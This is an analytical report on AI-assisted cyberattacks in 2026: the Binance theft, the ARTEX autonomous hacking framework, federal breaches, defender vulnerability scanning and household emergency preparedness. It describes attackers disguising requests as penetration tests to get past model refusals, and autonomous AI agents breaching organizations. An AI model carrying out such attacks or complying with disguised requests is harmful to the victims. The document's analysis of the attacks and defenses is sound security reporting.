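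One of those colleagues was looking for a new job. In September he received a message from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its "chief executive". He then downloaded a coding test, which installed more malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an AI tool that Binance runs internally to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen login details to run a script on the service that approves payments from Binance's wallets. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the first transfers took almost $400 million. Binance's staff were already investigating when another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the wallets. They lost time because they had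 to invent a procedure for cutting off the attackers' access.

The thieves were also in a hurry. Much of the money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar and whose issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis watched the thieves swap $325 million of these for $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze, giving up 12% to finish within 20 minutes. The first freezes came 54 minutes after the theft began. Other companies eventually froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving the thieves with up to $3.5 billion. Binance says it will cover the whole loss itself.

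AI played a smaller part in this than the size of the theft might suggest. According to Greig, the malware in June was disguised as an installer for a popular AI coding tool, so AI served as bait. The internal AI tool helped the attackers move from one computer to others, but neither Greig nor Constantin explains how. It may have had permission to reach many systems. Neither mentions malware written by AI or a deepfake (AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person) on the video call, where an accomplice could have played the chief executive.

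Outside experts think AI did more behind the scenes, helping North Korean hackers research their targets and deceive people, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026). In The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*, Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs said the group's new techniques suggested ample use of AI, but that "their bread and butter is the human part".

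The clearest sign of automation was how the money moved after the theft. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. An ordinary script could do that too, so it is only weak evidence of AI. *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, quotes Joshua Saxe of the AI security company Abundant Security. Saxe thought North Korea had people who could have carried out the theft before AI, but he worried about how many other groups could now attempt something similar.

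### Older tricks, and where the money goes

The other large thefts support Saxe's view. The Bybit attackers compromised the laptop of a software developer at another company Bybit relied on and stole the developer's login details, according to the FBI's account in Fortune. In April 2026 a different North Korean group took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, after a long deception that included meeting people in person (Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*). The FBI and Japanese police had also blamed TraderTraitor for a $308 million theft from the exchange DMM Bitcoin (FBI 2024), well before the current generation of AI models.

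Ordinary programmers are targets too. The Record describes a group linked to North Korea that stole up to $12 million in early 2026 by infecting 2,726 web developers' computers. The group would need more than 500 such campaigns to match Binance, which explains why North Korea's best hackers spend months on a single company.

After a theft, the hackers pass the money to Chinese criminal groups that launder it, Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told The Straits Times (*North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*). American officials say the money then helps pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and Barnhart says it also helps pay for drones. By one estimate, TraderTraitor's takings could cover nearly half the cost of North Korea's banned weapons programs. That share is a guess, because outsiders can't audit the weapons budget, but the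 claim that stolen money helps fund the programs is well supported. United Nations investigators have reached the same conclusion, and North Korea has few other ways to earn billions under heavy sanctions.

North Korea also sends its citizens to work secretly for technology and financial companies abroad, where they earn wages for the government and steal data. The FBI warned about this again on 13 October. TRM leaves this income out of its totals, so the country's full earnings from cyber operations are higher.

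Luckey was right that North Korea is making money, and since the money pays for weapons, his division between financial and strategic motives hardly applies to it. But North Korea is a poor example of his main point. The attackers got in because two engineers installed something they shouldn't have. Binance is not running "old, outdated systems", and it does not attribute the theft to a missing patch.

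### AI agents that steal records

Other criminals have relied on AI much more heavily. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Gambit described an operation in which autonomous AI agents broke into 27 organizations in under a week and stole more than 600,000 payment records, TechRadar reported. The operators spent roughly $7,000 over four weeks, or about $260 per organization and a little over one cent per record.

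This is the best support for Luckey's claim that attackers are "very fast-moving", although it rests on one company's research. Gambit thought the attackers wanted money and were probably Chinese. The 27 were breached "to varying degrees", so some may have lost very little, and a stolen payment record does not always lead to a fraudulent payment.

The tool that worried the FBI most is ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security specialists look for a system's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission. An operator types in a target and a goal. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, ARTEX then splits the goal into smaller tasks and gives them to AI agents, which scan the target, try ways in and choose their next step from the results. ARTEX relies on outside AI models. Attackers mostly choose the Chinese DeepSeek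 models, which are cheap and rarely refuse if the operator presents the work as a penetration test.

The developer took ARTEX offline on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Copies still circulate, along with a paid version. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

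On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main cases.

| Target | Suspects | What AI did | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking attacker | Ran the attack, using ARTEX with Claude Code agents | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
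| More than 90 organizations | Seven people whom South Korean police arrested | ARTEX carried out most of the attacks | About 8.2 million records |
| Customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing computers | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, according to Microsoft | ARTEX tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts | At least 162 customers compromised |
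| More than 200 organizations in 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | ARTEX attacked them | At least nine compromised |

Some reports confuse attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says this number counts attempted sign-ins. Confirmed successes are about 7% of that number, and the rate for Vapor Panda is between 4% and 5%. These rates are minimums, and they are not far from the 10% that the PHP2Shell attackers achieved against firewalls. Most attempts by these AI-assisted attackers fail, but the attackers can make a great many.

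The FBI said some attackers had gone from first targeting an organization to privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that this was the fastest result, not the average, and that the South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as a second login step. Taking advantage of such gaps doesn't require a new exploit, and neither does using compromised application identities (the accounts that programs use to sign in to one another), as the attackers did against ConnectWise's customers.

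One part of the FBI's warning does fit Luckey's argument closely. The bureau found that ARTEX was especially good at attacking systems that get less attention than an organization's main ones, such as supplier portals, employee apps and "legacy services". A human attacker with limited time might skip a forgotten supplier portal, but an AI agent can check every such system for very little money. Old systems are in danger here because attackers can now search everywhere, which is slightly different from Luckey's point about how fast they build exploits.

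Amazon's decoy systems recorded another use of AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents searched for login keys to commercial AI services, and the thieves used the stolen keys to pay for more searching, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon could not confirm what the agents had achieved outside its decoys. In a separate campaign, attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon had moderate confidence that these attackers were groups linked to China.

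The FBI saw no sign of an attack in any of the outages. It issued its ARTEX alert on the day of the nationwide ground stop, but the alert was about campaigns going back to August. Around the time of the ground stop, a ransomware group called n0n listed JPMorgan and Visa among its victims. Ransomware groups have reason to exaggerate, and JPMorgan denied the claim.

### Spies and infrastructure

For the strategic half of Luckey's claim, the public evidence consists mainly of government warnings and a few breaches that officials have barely described.

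In April 2026, six American agencies, including the FBI, the NSA and CISA, reported that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers across critical infrastructure. These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps and valves, and many are old and difficult to patch. In August, the FBI warned that a China-linked group it calls QTFY was targeting the military and critical infrastructure.

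The two warnings establish that foreign groups are attacking these systems, which makes Luckey's claim about strategic motives plausible. But targeting a power company does not prove that anyone has a foothold there, meaning hidden access that an attacker keeps for later use, perhaps in a war. The warnings also do not establish that the attackers needed AI.

In the week after Luckey's interview, a series of breaches at federal agencies became public. The New York Times reported that hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public information such as social media posts and satellite images. Investigators suspected that the hackers had used ARTEX, and two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that early signs pointed to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026).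 This account so far relies on anonymous sources, but if it is confirmed, it will be the clearest known case of AI agents breaking into an American intelligence system. The director's office said there had been no disruption to classified systems or critical capabilities.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed its breach on 24 November, saying an intruder had reached "a limited subset of its systems". The disruption made it harder for banks to file reports of suspicious transactions, and the agency extended deadlines to 30 December. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’* reported no evidence that the intruder had reached the main databases of financial reports and company owners. The agency has not said who did it or whether the intruder took anything.

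Companies that file reports with FinCEN in bulk began to see failures on 18 November, the day Luckey made his "soon enough" remark, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. FinCEN has not confirmed that the intrusion caused the failures. Nothing suggests Luckey knew about the intrusion, and he mentioned neither the Treasury nor financial reports.

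Hackers got into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to look up wanted and missing people. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed an investigation but gave no details. An Air Force cloud computing platform called Cloud One also had an intrusion, which a source described as minor. Computer Crime Research Center's *String of US Federal Breaches Widens* (2026) found no firm attribution for any of these breaches and no established link among them. Investigators have reportedly suspected an AI tool in only one of the four, the CIA case.

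Clayton's statement on 22 November that the recent outages were "not state-sponsored" does not conflict with these breaches, although Freedom Bunker presented the two as contradictory. Clayton was talking about failures at Microsoft, the FAA and the banks. A foreign service could have been reading the CIA's collection of social media posts at the same time without causing any of those failures, since spies usually want the system they are reading to keep working.

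### AI speed or ordinary weaknesses

Ordinary weaknesses account for nearly all the recorded financial harm. North Korea stole about $9.4 billion in less than two years (Chainalysis' figure for 2025 plus TRM's for 2026). More than four-fifths came from Binance and Bybit, where the thieves started with developers' computers and stolen login details. AI may have helped them choose and deceive their victims at Binance, and perhaps launder the money faster, but the theft would probably have been possible without it.

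AI made much more difference to the theft of data. Without it, seven suspects in South Korea could hardly have attacked more than 90 organizations so quickly, and the operation Gambit described would have needed a sizeable team. Yet the South Korean banks had left out a login step that has been standard advice for years, and the ConnectWise attackers signed in with compromised identities. In both cases AI let a small group try more targets, and poor security let the group into some of them.

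Very little of the known damage came from new exploits arriving faster than owners can patch, the mechanism Luckey emphasized. The clearest example is still the PHP2Shell attack on 25 systems. The known damage may be small because such attacks are new, or because the people best at them are spies whose break-ins nobody has found yet.

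## Whether AI will favor defenders in the long run

Luckey expects defenders, or at least those who use AI well, to come out ahead eventually. TechRadar quotes him as saying that until then "people are going to have to pick up the pace". The prediction suits him as co-founder of a company that sells AI for defense, and he did not explain on stage why it should come true. Others have made a reasonable argument for it, though.

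### The argument for defenders

A company that writes software has its source code, the text its programmers work on. Attackers often have only the finished program, which is much harder to read. That helps Microsoft, but it does little for open-source software such as PHP, whose code anyone can download.

Software makers can also search new code for flaws before they release it. In the long run this may matter most, because a flaw removed before release needs no patch for customers to install. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicts "far more secure software" for this reason.

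AI companies can give defenders their strongest models before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic has done this since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software.

Old flaws may also run out. Officials and security experts told McLaughlin (2026, *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*) that AI is only finding bugs that were always there, not creating new ways to attack. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he sees a "bell curve", in which discoveries peak and then decline as developers fix the underlying problems. On this view, the record patch counts of 2026 are a sign of progress.

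Nobody knows how many flaws are left, but researchers can estimate the number the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program has about 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 flaws in total. If only four are the same, it has about 2,500.

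Calif, Wiz and then Dan Lorenc's team at Chainguard all found the same PHP2Shell flaw. Lorenc's team knew only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw that night with little more than a request to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", according to his post in *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026). The overlap suggests that PHP has few other flaws as bad and as easy to find. But that inference holds only if the teams search independently, and teams using similar AI models may all look in the same places and miss the same flaws.

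### The argument for attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw to get into a network, while a defender has to find every flaw. A security researcher at Vanderbilt University makes this common argument in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. But attackers usually have to do more once they are inside, and if the network is well monitored, a single mistake can expose them. If an intruder needs four further steps, each with a 30% chance of alerting someone, the chance of alerting someone along the way is 76%.

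The bigger problem for defenders is that a patch protects only the organizations that install it, and attackers can use it to locate the flaw before other organizations have installed it.

Many devices never get patches. McLaughlin describes years of connecting nearly everything, including refrigerators, to the internet without designing for security. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* mostly defends AI but concedes that defenders are unlikely to check much of the legacy code that today's software depends on.

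Developers also keep writing new code with new flaws in it, so the supply of flaws may never run out.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

A small calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that attackers could exploit. Defenders find a share d of them first and release fixes. An organization that uses the program installs a share i of those fixes in time. The number of flaws that attackers can still use against it is

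100(1 − d·i)

If defenders find 90 of 100 flaws first and the organization installs half of the fixes in time, attackers can still use 55 of the flaws. If it installs 95% of the fixes in time, they can use only 14.5. Better discovery would help much less, since an organization that installed half of the fixes would still have 50 usable flaws even if defenders found all 100 first.

The formula multiplies d by i, so raising the lower one helps more. If defenders found only half the flaws and the organization installed 95% of the fixes, 52.5 flaws would remain, and better discovery would help more. Installation currently looks weaker. Organizations completely fixed 26% of CISA's listed flaws in 2025. That figure is not quite the same as i, but if i were 0.26, 74 flaws would remain even with perfect discovery.

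Cutting the number of flaws reduces the danger by a smaller proportion. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any particular usable flaw, cutting the number of such flaws from 55 to 15 lowers the chance of finding at least one from about 94% to 54%.

The formula also overstates the benefit of finding flaws, because it leaves out what attackers learn from patches. Suppose attackers can exploit 5% of the flaws that nobody has published, and 50% of those with a public patch that the organization has not installed. If defenders never search, attackers can exploit 5 of the 100 flaws. If defenders find 90 and the organization installs half the fixes, attackers can exploit 23, nearly all of them revealed by patches, so the search has made the organization less safe. If it installs 95% of the fixes, attackers can exploit fewer than three.

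In general, the search helps an organization only if

i > 1 − u/r

where u is the share of unpublished flaws that attackers can exploit and r is the share of published, unpatched ones. With the numbers above, the organization has to install more than 90% of the fixes to benefit.

These percentages are invented, but one consequence of the formula favors Luckey's side. AI raises u by helping attackers find flaws by themselves. If u rose from 5% to 30%, the organization would benefit from the search as long as it installed more than 40% of the fixes. So the better attackers become at finding flaws, the stronger the case for defenders to search for them too, even when many owners are slow to patch.

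New code changes the long-run result because it adds flaws. If an organization starts with 100 flaws and each year removes 45% of them (d = 0.9, i = 0.5) and gains 20 from new code, the number falls to 75, then 61, and levels off at about 44. If it removes 85.5% a year, the number levels off at about 23. Steinhauer's curve would fall but flatten well above zero unless developers caught more flaws before release.

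### What AI has found so far

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

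AI models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI's Patch the Planet program led the team that wrote the PHP2Shell fixes.

The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that this total covers only 33 organizations. Anthropic, which sells the model, expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful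 AI models to more security teams*, but this is an extrapolation.

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a list of what it finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted the entries on that list in November.

| Search | Flaws found | Checked by people | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser, spring 2026 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
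| Glasswing partners, plus Anthropic's confirmed open-source findings, by October 2026 | About 135,000 | All, according to Anthropic | More than 9,300 patches |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, by 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | About 6,000 by early October | 217 marked as fixed |

Firefox is the best case for defenders because Mozilla wrote the browser, could fix it without asking anyone, and updates most copies automatically. The 271 flaws were more than ten times the number Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

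The partners' results are harder to judge. Dividing 9,300 patches by 135,000 flaws gives about 7%, but one patch can fix several flaws, and companies may fix their internal systems without releasing a patch. The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher for most of them to have been fixed.

The open-source results are poor, but probably not as poor as the table suggests. The headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reflects VulnCheck's figure of 217, but VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier count by the same VulnCheck researcher, found 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 on its list. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained of "something fishy about the data"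 (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also disputes that Anthropic's Mythos models find flaws better than other models do.

Even 442 fixes would be only about 1% of the findings. Anthropic says this is because flaws have become easy to find and people cannot check, report and patch them fast enough. Companies that own their code do better. They patched more than 2,100 flaws with a tool Anthropic made for them in the first three weeks after its release in the spring.

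VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and presented this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the project was meant to help defenders find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them, so the low number could equally be a sign of success. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic's help.

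### False alarms

Most open-source programs depend on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A false report takes up hours they could have spent fixing real flaws. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The reports have improved. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said that AI reports 18 months ago were "appalling", while Anthropic's are now as good as those from people and sometimes better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes him and describes a check of 97 serious findings from Anthropic's new scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

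By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Months earlier, five reports to curl from a Mythos model had contained one real vulnerability.

The same scanner could produce both results. Suppose it raises five false alarms in every program it searches. In a program with 95 real flaws, 5% of its reports would be false, but in one with only two flaws left, 71% would be. People have searched curl's code very thoroughly, so it may have few flaws left. If that explains curl's false alarms, they will become a bigger share of reports everywhere as software gets safer.

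Another reason is disagreement over which flaws are serious. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even when a flaw is real, an exaggerated rating can do harm by pushing a minor fix ahead of an urgent one.

Anthropic's new scanner sends reports to maintainers without a person checking them first, so maintainers learn of real flaws sooner but have to do the checking themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with the serious reports they now get. AI may eventually do more of the checking. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux.

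### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have a head start only while attackers lack similar models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but only to organizations it approves. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. At the lowest, a company's security team can investigate break-ins and confirm flaws in its own systems. The middle level adds mock attacks on systems the team has permission to test. The highest is for a few organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic reviews these organizations with the US government.

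Anthropic tested the safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, by giving it ten hacking challenges five times each. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. At the lowest level of access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

The safeguards therefore work well against people who ask openly. Attackers have reason to disguise their requests, and some get through. For example, the attacker who stole data from three South Korean banks used Claude Code agents.

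Restrictions can also keep defenders from getting help. Writing from Australia in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Murray noted that the US government had caused Anthropic to block access to Mythos and Fable over fears that foreign adversaries would misuse them. Anthropic was offering both again by October, but defenders abroad could reasonably worry about relying on them.

Models that anyone can download are the more lasting problem, because users can remove the safeguards. The Vanderbilt researcher says these models trail the best restricted ones "by mere months". If downloadable models catch up with OpenAI's Astra models in 2027, as the UK AI Security Institute expects, defenders have about a year at most.

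The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its downloadable model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. People who download the model can also train it further, which may restore what Moonshot removed. The filtering probably gives defenders very little extra time.

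A year would be enough to deal with a single flaw, since a serious bug that Mythos finds takes about two weeks to patch on average and most owners would install the patch within the following months. But Anthropic has a long queue of findings. In about six months, people reviewed roughly 6,000 of its 29,000 open-source findings. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, and by November Anthropic had added thousands more.

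Cisco, which makes network equipment, supports giving defenders early access to strong models, according to FedTech's *Cisco* (2026). It also wants the government to stop slowing down fixes. A company that sells cloud services to federal agencies may have to repeat a long approval process after changing its product, even if the change only removes a flaw. Exempting security fixes would have little downside and would make early access more useful.

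### Where the experts disagree

The most widely read warning that week came from Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter and a founding partner of the investment firm Silver Buckshot Ventures. She wrote on X on 17 November that the outages were "just the opening chapter" of a "vulnpocalypse", in which AI helps people find flaws far faster than companies can fix them. Her thread drew more than a million views, according to Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026).

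Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, checked Perlroth's claims against the data and found them partly right. The number of published flaws has more than doubled. But an independent recount found that the number of the most urgent ones had hardly increased, and Lichtenberg could not confirm her claim that serious flaws had tripled from the sources he checked. Perlroth also cited an average time to exploit of −7 days. VulnCheck's median, which a few very early attacks cannot distort, was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. So attackers are getting faster, but the typical exploited flaw still leaves owners some time.

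Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who spent over a decade at the NSA, gave a calmer account of the same week. She thought large organizations were using AI to stay "one step ahead of attackers", and that their patches sometimes broke things. Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026) reports that she would start with water, hospitals and power, use AI to find and fix flaws in their code, and build AI defenses around systems that nobody can patch.

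Her last suggestion matters most for legacy systems because it could protect them even when i is zero, but it is also the least proven. An AI defense would have to recognize an attack on an old machine and stop it without interrupting the water supply. The British tests offer no evidence on this because nobody was defending the network.

Perlroth and Neuberger disagree less than their tone suggests. Perlroth accepted that "screwy updates" had caused most of the outages. Neuberger suggested that multiple patches had brought down the NSA's network and said "No one is immune," according to Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Perlroth has not ruled out a good outcome. At a security conference in 2025, she said people could "still steer AI" but that the window was closing fast (TechRepublic's *Former New York Times Reporter Issues Warning at Black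 Hat* (2025)).

Observers disagree more about the end state. Anthropic expects a world in which hacking is "far less prevalent". Bloomberg's editors imagine defenses that eventually work automatically, without users noticing. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, thinks defenders could win but won't, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*.

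Lee accepts that defense is possible, so he and the optimists differ mainly over whether people will do the work. Their different experiences may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's best results come from software whose makers can update it quickly, while Lee's customers run plants full of equipment that is hard to patch or replace.

Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, doubts that AI by itself favors either side, since both can use a model that finds flaws. He wants developers to build new software to be secure from the start. He has some interest in recommending this, since it is his own field of research. The approach would reduce the number of new flaws without relying on customers to install patches, but it wouldn't help software already in use.

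Few people say how long the transition will last. More than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security expect attacks to become constant and more destructive over the next year and a half, according to a summary of an Axios report in 72news.ru's *Состояние Хуанга выросло на 33 млрд долларов после возвращения в Nvidia* (2026). This forecast covers only the near future and doesn't mean the danger will end in 2028. Browsers and cloud services could be much safer by then, because their makers can fix them directly. Water plants and factories will probably need much longer, since many of their owners will have to replace equipment they had planned to keep for decades.

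## What three days of supplies would cover

At DealBook, Luckey advised households to keep much the same supplies that American emergency agencies have recommended for years, so his advice could be sound even if he was wrong about hackers.

### The official advice

*Build A Kit*, the checklist on the US government's preparedness site Ready.gov, recommends a gallon of water per person per day for "several days", food that won't spoil, a radio, a flashlight and a first aid kit. It suggests adding medicine and cash as needed.

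Luckey's figure of three days matches an older wording. *Build An Emergency Kit* (2022), a nearly identical list, recommended at least 72 hours of supplies. *Gather Emergency Supplies*, a 2016 page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended at least three days of food and water. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) still urges people to store at least three days' worth, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US*.

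The three-day figure seems to come from how long rescuers may need to reach people. FLASH's *build a disaster supply kit to enhance your safety*, from an American non-profit that promotes safer homes, explains that households with supplies leave emergency crews free to help those who can't help themselves. The British government gives the same reason for its own three-day advice. Three days is a convention, though. FLASH recommends three to seven days of food and water, and the Alabama Department of Public Health recommends two weeks of food.

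Two senior officials contradicted this guidance in November. Asked whether Americans needed to stockpile food and water as Britain recommends, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said "Absolutely not" and added that Britain lacks America's resiliency, according to Freedom Bunker's *We Don't See A Crisis Coming* (2026). Mullin's department includes FEMA, which runs Ready.gov. Vance also said no, though he added that "you have to be prepared for everything". Both men probably meant that nothing new had happened to justify stocking up. The official advice hadn't changed, but a listener could easily have concluded that it had.

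### A household of four

At a gallon per person per day, four people need 12 gallons of water for three days, which is about 45 liters and weighs 100 pounds. The British checklist includes three liters of drinking water per person per day, or 36 liters for the same household, plus extra for cooking and washing, so the two standards are close.

The prices below are round assumptions for an American supermarket or hardware store.

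| Item | Amount | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | 12 gallons at $1.25 | $15 |
| Food that needs no cooking | 4 people for 3 days at $8 a day each | $96 |
| Battery or hand-crank radio | 1 | $30 |
| Flashlights with spare batteries | 2 | $25 |
| Power bank for phones | 1 | $20 |
| First aid kit and manual can opener | 1 of each | $20 |
| Total | | $206 |

Apart from medicine, Luckey mentioned only water and food, which come to $111. Most families would spend less than the full $206 because they already own a flashlight and some canned food. They can also eat the stored food before it expires and replace it, so they are mostly buying groceries early. Filling clean bottles from the tap costs almost nothing.

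Cash belongs in the kit but isn't an expense, because the household keeps it. FLASH recommends it because banks and cash machines may be unavailable for long periods. Cash would have been the most useful item in the kit for a Chase customer on 16 November.

Luckey asked for "dry food", but dry pasta and rice need heat and extra water, and an electric stove doesn't work in a blackout. The British list specifies food that needs no cooking or refrigeration, such as canned fish, dried fruit and nuts. At 2,000 calories a day each, four people need 24,000 calories over three days.

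### Refilling prescriptions early

About half of Americans take a prescription medicine every day, according to *Build A Kit*. Pharmacies can usually fill an ordinary prescription early, but insurers generally won't pay until the patient has used most of the previous supply, often 75% to 85%. At an 80% threshold, a patient with a 30-day supply can refill from day 24, with six days left. Luckey advised refilling with 72 hours left, which would be day 27, so most people can follow his advice. Someone who does this every month always has at least three days of medicine at home.

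Setting aside extra medicine is harder for people who take tightly controlled drugs, including strong painkillers and many medicines for attention deficit disorder. Federal law doesn't allow refills of these drugs, so patients need a new prescription each time, and many pharmacies won't fill it more than a day or two early. Many states relax their rules on early refills after a governor declares an emergency, but a governor might not declare one over a software failure.

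### Can the country recover in three days?

Luckey chose three days for a different reason than the agencies did. Adevărul reported that he thinks the country can restore everything in about that time. He may have meant this loosely. Taken literally, the claim fits only some past disruptions.

| Disruption | What failed | Time to recover | Would stored food and water have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
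| US outages, November 2026 | Email, air traffic communications, bank payments and other services | From about an hour to a day and a half | No |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Electricity | Less than a day for nearly everyone | A little; cash, a radio and a flashlight helped more |
| Texas winter storm, February 2021 | Electricity, then water in many places | About four days for power, longer for safe tap water | Yes, but many people needed heat more urgently |
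| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel deliveries to the eastern US | Five days, with local shortages afterwards | No; a full tank would have |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Pharmacy claims and payments to doctors and hospitals | About two weeks for most pharmacies, months for some services | No; spare medicine would have |
| Typhoon Mawar, Guam, May 2023 | Electricity, and water in many places | Weeks | Yes, for the first few days |
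| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Electricity, water and phones | About 11 months until the last customers had power | Yes, for the first few days |

Of the events in the table, only the November outages and the Iberian blackout ended within three days. The table exaggerates how often recovery takes longer, because people remember the worst disasters and forget the many power cuts that last an afternoon. But it shows that Americans can't count on having everything back in three days.

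Recovery is fastest when the equipment is intact. Spanish and Portuguese engineers could restart power plants and reconnect the grid one region at a time. On Guam, the typhoon knocked out power to 98% of customers, and a week later only about a quarter of the island had it back, according to an analysis by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Crews had to repair damaged lines before restoring service.

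Cyberattacks can fall between these extremes. The attackers at Colonial and Change Healthcare used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It leaves machines physically intact, but the victim has to check or rebuild many of them before trusting them again. Repairs took more than three days in both cases, which counts against Luckey's view for the kind of emergency he warned about. Both attacks began with stolen login details for an account with no second login step, so the attackers didn't need a new exploit.

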